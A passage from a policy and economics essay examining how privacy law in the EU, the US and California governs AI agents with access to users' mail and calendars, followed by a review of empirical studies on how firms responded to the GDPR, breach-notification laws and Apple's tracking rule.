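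Using personal data to book a flight the user asked for is easy to justify, because the vendor needs the data to perform its contract. Training a model on the user's mail, or using it to choose advertisements, needs another legal basis. The vendor can ask for consent, which must be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. It can also claim a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Facebook that a company can rely on a contract only for data use that is objectively indispensable to that contract. In 2024 it ruled that the data minimisation principle prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Both rulings restrict data collection and reuse, the practices on which critics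 of data-dependent vendors have their best evidence.

Mailboxes also contain details about health, religion and politics. A vendor generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to process these, because a contract is not enough.

The security duty lets a company consider cost and the state of the art. A leak does not prove that a company's security was inadequate, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the company must prove its security was adequate. This partly makes up for users' inability to inspect a vendor's security, at least once a case reaches court.

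### The American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies on its power to stop deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If Meta used Muse conversations for advertising after promising not to, the FTC could act on the broken promise. FTC staff also warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. The FTC has fewer grounds for a deception case against a vendor that promises little.

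The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test is close to the economic idea of under-investment. A vendor that refused to spend $10 million to prevent $25 million of harm could fail it, regardless of what the vendor had promised users. But the FTC has to prove the injury case by case, and it can usually seek civil penalties only from a company that breaks an earlier order or a specific rule.

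California's privacy law goes further. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, and its regulations tie that purpose to what consumers would reasonably expect. The law counts the contents of email and text messages as sensitive information unless the business is the intended recipient, which an agent vendor normally is not. Under rules in force since January 2026, a business that processes sensitive information must itself assess whether the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. For processing that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to do so.

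Larger companies must also undergo independent cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in April 2028. The requirement covers businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, so California treats dependence on data as a reason to check security. It can also cover a large subscription vendor because of its revenue and number of users.

About 20 states have general privacy laws. Most let a company collect what it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a broader notice permits broader collection. Maryland's law, which has covered data processing since April 2026, instead limits collection to what a company needs for the specific product or service the consumer requested. A vendor can't widen that limit by rewriting its notice, but it can by offering a broader service.

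### An agent told to "sort out my travel"

Suppose a user has connected their accounts to an agent and types "sort out my travel" before a conference in Lisbon. The table compares what the agent needs for this task with what it can access.

| Step | What the errand needs | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Find the trip | The conference invitation | The whole mailbox |
| Check the dates | Whether the user is free on four days | Every calendar entry, including medical appointments |
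| Choose a hotel | A budget and a preferred area | Years of purchases |
| Book | Identity details for the airline; a name, dates and payment for the hotel | One full profile for both |
| Afterwards | Confirmations until the trip and any expense claim are over | A permanent memory of the trip |

A vendor could build the agent to stay within the middle column. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, gives a similar example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, a company could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or just ask the organiser about that employee. The calendar tool could likewise answer "free" or "busy" without showing the appointments. The AEPD stresses that the result depends on how the company designs the process and the instructions it gives, whether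 a person or an agent does the work.

The AEPD also uses travel as an example of an agent that adds no new processing. If an agent replaces the person who books an organisation's travel and uses the same services, the data involved is the same, or possibly less, because employees would no longer visit travel sites that track them with cookies. The comparison is less reassuring for a personal AI assistant, since someone who books travel at work doesn't normally read the traveller's private mail.

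It is harder to say which data is necessary when the user wants the trip arranged well. The agent could find in the mailbox that the user is recovering from surgery and needs a lift, see in the calendar that a parent's birthday falls on the return date, and learn from old messages that a friend lives in Lisbon. Each detail could improve the trip, so the vendor can argue that each is necessary. Berrick observes that agents may be most valuable for tasks that involve highly sensitive data.

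Data minimisation limits a vendor to the data necessary for its purpose, but the vendor initially defines that purpose. If the purpose is to book a trip, most of the user's mailbox is off limits, but if it is to act as a personal assistant, almost nothing is. Data minimisation is therefore weakest for the products with the widest access. New America gives the example of an assistant that remembers a search for a physical therapist and later uses it, unasked, in an application for disability accommodations. Its researchers think that combining information in this way makes it nearly impossible to define purposes in advance.

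Regulators could limit this by judging necessity for each task rather than for the service as a whole. The GDPR's rule on default settings points that way, because it limits processing to the data necessary for "each specific purpose". The vendor could still connect the mailbox, but the agent could open it only for tasks that need it. The ICO's January 2026 report on agents lists overly broad purposes as a risk, and its examples of poor practice include connecting systems to databases that their tasks don't need. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the ICO recognises that organisations "might be tempted" to set broad purposes or give agents unfettered access. However, the ICO's report offers early thoughts, and it is unsettled whether regulators will insist on judging each task separately.

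### Consent to requests nobody can foresee

The GDPR requires consent to be specific, but a user who connects a mailbox to an agent agrees to tasks that neither the user nor the vendor has thought of yet. New America adds that a single request can set off actions across dozens of services without the user seeing or authorising them.

Asking users for consent more often has drawbacks. At a webinar reported by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, Anthropic's Ashley Zlatinov described an agent that asks for approval "every 15 or 20 seconds" and warned of consent fatigue like that caused by cookie banners. Zlatinov suggested always asking about high-risk actions and letting users adjust the rest. This seems sensible, but it leaves the vendor to decide which actions are high-risk. In the permission study by Wu and colleagues, people approved much sharing that the task didn't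 need even when each request carried a warning, so more detailed consent would probably not limit data to what the task needs, as minimisation is meant to do.

### People who never used the agent

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so a user who gives an agent a friend's messages is unlikely to be violating it. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for that activity, so the vendor is still responsible. The vendor can't rely on its contract with the user to justify processing the friend's data, and the user can't consent for the friend. The vendor will probably have to claim a legitimate interest, a claim that depends partly on what the friend could reasonably expect.

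The friend has a right to see the data, to object to its use and sometimes to have it deleted. To exercise these rights, the friend would need to know which agent had read the messages. The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A vendor whose agent reads mail from thousands of strangers would have a good case that it is exempt.

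American rules leave similar gaps. The FTC's deception power mainly protects people who relied on a company's promise, and the friend received none. Its unfairness power could cover the friend, but only if the FTC can show substantial injury. The same weakness exposed the friends of Facebook's app users, who could make little use of their rights while they did not know about the apps.

### Unclear responsibility

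An errand may involve a model provider, an agent vendor and several toolmakers. Suppose the Lisbon agent sends a hotel-search tool the words "lift needed after surgery", and the tool logs them. If the toolmaker processes the request only on the vendor's behalf, the vendor remains responsible as controller. If the toolmaker uses the words for its own purposes, such as advertising, it becomes a controller for that use. A model provider that trains on the text also becomes a controller for that use.

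The legal answer is fairly clear once the facts are known, but the facts are harder to establish. The AEPD notes that outside services may store personal data in their own logs or in the memory of their own agents. The ICO lists as its first new risk the difficulty of deciding who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) highlights this problem where an agent combines several vendors' products. But the ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

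The AEPD is more concrete about security. It recommends the "rule of 2" as a minimum: without human supervision, an agent should never combine reading material from uncontrolled sources, accessing sensitive information and acting automatically. An agent that answers email by itself is the AEPD's example of one that breaks the rule. Robb's Marketplace agent also read strangers' messages, had access to a home address and replied without approval. Meta would have known the idea, because the AEPD cites a post on Meta's own AI blog as one version of it. The guidance gives organisations a clear standard, but it does not cover agents that consumers such as Robb use at home.

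### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk and leaves personal data mainly to the GDPR. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily "high-risk", a category that includes uses in education and the administration of justice. An ordinary travel assistant would probably not be high-risk.

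Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them resilient to manipulation by outsiders, which could include some prompt injection. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers of the most powerful models must also protect them against theft, which protects the model more than a user's email. They must address privacy risks only when those risks are "systemic", with a significant effect across the EU.

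Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act divides duties poorly for agents. Providers of the most powerful models must manage risks throughout a model's life, but they rarely see what happens in a particular person's inbox. The companies that supply or use high-risk systems are closer to the harm, but most of their data duties apply before launch. A single company might also run a person's calendar, finance and browsing agents. Even if each agent used data appropriately, the company could combine all of it or expose it in one breach.

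### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Article 88c of the proposal concerned legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems, according to a discussion paper from the Council of the EU. The article would therefore cover running an agent as well as training its model. The EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the article, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify AI training, after a case-by-case assessment.

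Member states first rejected the article and then revived it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft of 15 April 2026 that opposed the article. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a draft of 21 May also left it out. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that included a version of the article.

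Observers describe the new text differently. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a post by the privacy group that the lawyer Max Schrems founded, Article 88bis would presume that a company's interest in using personal data "in the context of AI" outweighs people's rights, even if they have never been customers. The post also argues that the remaining safeguards repeat duties companies already have. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the changes more mildly, as clarifications of the lawful ground for AI training data, with a need to maintain safeguards. noyb campaigns against the change, and its phrase "digital expropriation" reflects that. But if its reading of the presumption is correct, the balancing test would protect the friend whose messages an agent reads much less. Regulators would then have to rely more on minimisation and purpose limitation,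 which would still apply.

The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Council would let websites measure their audience without asking permission for cookies. In tests by Bekos and colleagues, conversation titles left AI chat sites through analytics tools, among other routes, so this exemption could remove one of users' few chances to refuse, although the GDPR would still cover the titles.

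None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 17 November, the news site netzpolitik still described the changes to the GDPR as planned on its page about the *Digitaler Omnibus*.

### Enforcing the law or changing it

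One view is that existing law already covers critics' complaints and that regulators need to enforce it. New America's researchers expect the main problem to be safeguards breaking down when agents connect many services, rather than agents falling outside the law. The ICO has taken a similar position. In January 2026, it promised to monitor agents throughout the year and to work with developers so that they understand their legal duties.

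The size of the fines matters less than the chance of paying them. If, to use invented figures, a vendor gains €500 million from unlawfully using its users' email and faces a maximum fine of €2 billion, breaking the law is profitable on average when the chance of that fine is below 25%. The threshold rises if the vendor can delay paying for years. On this view, giving regulators more staff and speeding up their decisions would change vendors' incentives without new legislation.

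The view that privacy law mainly regulates notices and breaches, and leaves the incentive to collect data intact, fits American law fairly well but the GDPR less well. In the US, the FTC can punish a company for breaking its privacy promises, many states accept broad purposes if companies disclose them, and much of the remaining law takes effect after a leak. The GDPR's minimisation rule and the European rulings on advertising limit collection even by a company that has disclosed everything and had no breach. But an assistant's purpose can be so broad that these limits seldom apply.

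The Council's position would add to that weakness because it would make AI uses of data easier to justify while keeping the security duty. Rules that strengthen protection but not limits on collection can backfire in the model by Fainmesser and colleagues.

### Proposals aimed at the incentive

Liability would make vendors pay for harm that now falls on others. The GDPR already lets anyone harmed by a breach of its rules claim compensation, including for distress, even if they never used the product. When several companies share responsibility, each can owe the full amount. But individual claims are often too small to justify a lawsuit, and people must show they suffered damage. California avoids part of this problem by letting people claim a fixed sum, roughly $100 to $800 each, after certain thefts of data that a company failed to protect reasonably. Extending fixed sums to leaks by agents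 would give every vendor a reason to buy the $10 million safeguard, whatever its business model.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but an infringement of privacy does not by itself trigger liability under it. Liability also works better for leaks than for profiling, because profiling may influence what someone buys without causing an injury they can identify.

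The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would require companies that people trust with their data to act in those people's interests. The duty suits agents better than social networks, because an agent acts for its user much as a broker or an employee would, and the law already expects loyalty from brokers and employees. Under this duty, the Lisbon agent could not choose a hotel because the hotel paid the vendor a higher commission, or use the mention of surgery to sell insurance.

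Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier version of this duty of loyalty to users, arguing that directors of an advertising company also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that loyalty would forbid. That conflict seems to be a reason to write specific bans into the duty rather than rely on a general promise. Loyalty to the user also does little to protect the user's friend, and could even justify reading more of the friend's messages.

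Fainmesser and colleagues propose a tax on data, which would make collection less profitable, but lawmakers would have to decide what to tax. A New York bill introduced in 2021 would have taxed companies according to the number of New Yorkers whose data they collected. Under that bill, a vendor that stored the mailboxes of a million New Yorkers would have owed the same as a newsletter that stored only their addresses. Maryland has taxed revenue from digital advertising since 2022. Revenue is easier to measure, but taxing it gives a vendor no reason to stop training models on users' conversations.

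Lawmakers could also separate assistants from advertising. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from their main services with data from their other products without consent, and it can cover virtual assistants. A stricter rule would ban the use in advertising of anything a vendor's agent reads, even with consent, which would turn Meta's promise about Muse into a legal duty that Meta could not revise. Such a rule would be easier to check than a general duty to collect only what is necessary, but it would be narrower, because a vendor with no advertising business could still keep its users' mail to train its models.

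## How firms responded to privacy rules

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and California has required companies to disclose data breaches since 2003, long enough for economists to measure how firms responded. They have found fairly strong evidence that such rules reduce data collection, but mixed evidence that the rules make firms protect data better.

### How to isolate the effect of a rule

Most of these researchers use difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that European and American firms each stored 100 units of data before the GDPR, and that two years later the Europeans stored 120 and the Americans 150. The Europeans then stored 20% less than they would have if their data had grown as fast as the Americans', and researchers using this method would attribute that 20% to the GDPR.

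The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the trends matched before the rule, but something else can still affect one group at about the same time. A rule can also affect the comparison group. For example, American firms with European customers may obey the GDPR too, which makes its effect look smaller. Some rules also change the measurement. A law that makes companies disclose breaches raises the number of known breaches even if it prevents some.

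### Less data stored and fewer people tracked

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud-computing provider's monthly records of how much data each customer stores and how much computing it buys. It compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, allowing for differences in industry and earlier usage. The two groups' usage followed similar trends until the GDPR took effect. The European firms then fell behind the American ones by the amounts shown in the table.

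| Firms | Data stored, first year | Data stored, second year | Computing, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13% | −26% | −15% |
| Software | −11% | −25% | −15% |
| Services | −8% | −18% | −10% |
| Manufacturing | −26% | −40% | −32% |

Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. This suggests that European firms were not just moving their data to another provider or to their own computers. Computing fell too, so the firms were probably not just deleting files they never used. The records don't identify which data was personal. The sample also excludes firms with data centres on both continents, so the results are weak evidence about companies the size of Google or Meta.

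Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average and by 28% for software firms. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so software firms' total production costs rose by only about 0.6%. Larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data.

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, measured how many people a tracker can no longer observe when websites have to ask permission. They compared places covered and not covered by the GDPR, using data from an intermediary that tracks visitors across much of the online travel industry. The GDPR reduced the number of consumers the intermediary observed by 12.5%. The remaining consumers' cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, lasted about 8% longer, according to MLex's *Columbia, MIT economists find GDPR makes some consumers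 easier to track online* (2020).

If two of a website's ten visitors delete their cookies after each of three visits, a tracker sees eight people with full histories and six apparent strangers with one visit each. If those two can refuse tracking instead, the tracker sees only the eight, and its predictions are no longer distorted by the false strangers. Aridor and colleagues conclude that people who refuse tracking make those who agree to it more predictable. Advertisers valued the remaining consumers more on average, which offset some of the loss from tracking fewer people.

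Websites also sent data to fewer outside companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which advertising, analytics and other technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of that increase came from suppliers that use personal data, and from companies owned by Google and Facebook gaining relative share.

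According to Johnson and colleagues, the websites' requests for consent did not cause the concentration. Johnson and Shriver propose two other explanations in *Data minimization & concentration*: large suppliers can spend more on compliance, and websites may expect better products or better compliance from them.

### The dispute over apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut launches of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that in the long run app users lose about a third of the benefit they get from the market, not counting any benefit from better privacy.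 The remaining apps became less intrusive, though partly because of a trend that began before the GDPR.

A response from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps under its own policies, not because of the GDPR. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps in its store fell by more than 116,000 in one day, well before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million apps between the second and third quarters of 2018.

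Google's clean-up of its store greatly weakens the claim that the GDPR drove apps out, but not the claim that it reduced launches. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which the clean-up cannot explain. However, they had no unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR covers any app that processes the personal data of people in the EU. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Among developers that earned money from advertising, 38% reported lower revenue, as did almost all of those that sold data. Such losses are to be expected from a rule aimed at the incentives of developers that depend on data.

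### Breach notification and security

Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches are the best-studied test of whether rules improve security, because American states adopted them at different times. Lawmakers hoped people who received a warning would protect themselves, and that companies would invest in security to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a breach.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity-theft complaints made to the FTC across states from 2002 to 2009. They found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, which makes the comparison more credible. But the reduction may have come from people freezing their credit after being told of a breach, with no improvement in companies' security.

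The effects of breach notification laws seem to depend on their details. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that requiring firms to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while basic disclosure to consumers and the right to sue had small effects. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches increased identity-theft reports by 4%, possibly because people ignore warnings when they receive too many.

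Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured how old the software on companies' web servers was. Firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. Using records on 213,810 companies, Murciano-Goroff estimates that California's disclosure law led firms based there to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or a third of a month by one estimate. Companies with the most popular websites moved to software about a month newer. The true effect may be larger, because firms elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey the law.

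By contrast, *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* reports that firms increased their cyber-related investment where state laws were stricter or their risk of a breach was higher.

 

*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after breach notification laws took effect. But *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that some firms did not invest more, and that their insiders made larger profits from selling shares. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the later misuse of data, though other researchers have found fewer breaches at firms the laws cover. Breach counts are hard to interpret in either direction because the laws also affect which breaches become public.

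The laws can embarrass companies into better security only if customers react. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, followed a company's customers after a breach, which the experiments on users' choices did not do. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. The study used debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for the 20 weeks around the news. It compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with the 114 others, on the theory that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to go.

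Hydari and colleagues found no sign that customers left Home Depot after its breach. Sales could have fallen by more than 10% without the study detecting it, but visits probably did not fall by much more than 5%. The study compared two kinds of store, so it would also miss customers who cut back equally at both. The paper cites earlier research on another retailer, where customers spent less in the breached sales channel, moved to the other channel and gradually forgot about the breach. A Home Depot customer can switch by driving three miles, but someone whose agent has learned their habits over several years would find it harder to leave.

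Researchers have seldom tested the GDPR's effect on security, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). In a more recent study, *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, Frailey (2024) estimates that the GDPR cut a measure of the stolen data on illicit markets by 60%. Firms may have protected their data better, or they may have held less of it, as the cloud records suggest.

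Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, found that American firms affected by the GDPR lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value relative to other firms in the week enforcement began. According to the University of East Anglia, these firms also became less likely to report a breach, mainly because they reported less hacking and malware. The university suggests that greater spending on cybersecurity may explain this. If so, the decline is evidence that firms protected data better and did not only collect less of it.

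CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, estimates that the GDPR's requirement to notify people of data breaches has saved between €585 million and €1.4 billion in the EU by reducing identity theft. CNIL enforces the law, so it has an interest in showing that the law works. It estimates that 82% of the savings went to companies. The companies that leak data do not necessarily bear most of the harm, though, since a bank may have to cover a fraud that began with a breach at a shop.

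### Apple's rule on tracking

Companies can also set privacy rules. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, a number that companies use to recognise the same person in different apps.

Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple's change. The new rule blocked the identifier, but many apps still collected enough details about the phone to help recognise it. The researchers found a few apps using such details to compute a shared substitute identifier, which broke Apple's rules. They concluded that the change strengthened companies that already held large amounts of their own users' data.

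The rule was expensive for advertising companies. In February 2022 Meta told investors that it expected Apple's changes to reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Advertisers were also moving to TikTok at the time, and Meta had a reason to blame Apple. Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and grew by 16% in 2023, so any damage to its growth was temporary.

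European competition authorities objected to how Apple applied the rule. In March 2025 France's authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. People had to confirm twice to allow tracking by an outside app but only once to refuse, and Apple did not hold its own apps to the same standard. The authority found that smaller publishers suffered most, because they depend on data from other companies. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. Apple disputed both decisions.

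### Fines and the chance of being caught

Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 public GDPR fines totaling just over €3 billion. A quarter were under €2,000, and one restaurant paid €75. Meta's €1.2 billion fine and Amazon's €746 million fine made up almost two-thirds of the total. Meta's fine, the largest, was about 1% of its revenue in the previous year, while the legal maximum was 4%. Meta estimated that Apple's prompt asking users for permission to track them cost it more than seven times as much as the fine.

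Firms responded more strongly than the fines would suggest. According to Demirer and colleagues, European firms in the industries they studied behaved as though the GDPR cost them about €18 billion a year, several times the total of all public fines. Firms may have feared the maximum fine more than the typical one, or complied because business customers asked them to or because it was the law.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that stricter enforcement increases compliance. Firms in countries with stricter regulators cut their data storage by a further six percentage points in the second year, but the difference could be due to chance. The measure of strictness also came from a survey published in 2008, ten years before the GDPR applied. An earlier draft by Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more suppliers. By the end of 2018, websites'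 use of suppliers had returned to its previous level overall but remained lower in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. This is consistent with firms complying in a hurry, then relaxing where nobody was checking. Kesari's result on reporting to regulators also suggests that firms behave better when an authority is likely to find out.

### Which agent vendors gain from privacy rules

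The GDPR and Apple's rule reduced the flow of data between companies more clearly than they reduced what a company learns from its own users. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all get large amounts of data directly from users and now offer agents. A rule that made it harder for an outside agent to open a Gmail inbox would protect users, but it would also favour Google's own Gemini. Apple's new limits on agents' access to the Mac raise the same issue. The French decision suggests they could be judged by whether Apple's own assistant has to meet the same conditions.

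Large vendors can also spread the cost of compliance over more users. Demirer and colleagues found that data costs rose less for larger firms, and a start-up may have to hire its first privacy lawyer before it has much revenue. Small agent vendors can at least ask their own users for consent. The small advertising companies that websites dropped have no contact with the people they track and rely on websites to ask.

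This concentration may not last. The market for website suppliers was no more concentrated by the end of 2018 than before the GDPR, according to Johnson and colleagues, and the extra cost to software firms was small. The security benefits may also outweigh the harm from concentration. If fewer companies receive a person's data, fewer can leak it, and Murciano-Goroff found that larger firms updated their software most in response to California's law. But a large store of data attracts more attackers, as de Cornière and Taylor's model assumes. Concentration also persisted among advertising suppliers, where Google and Meta were already strong, so the overall decline in concentration is less reassuring about agents from companies that sell advertising.
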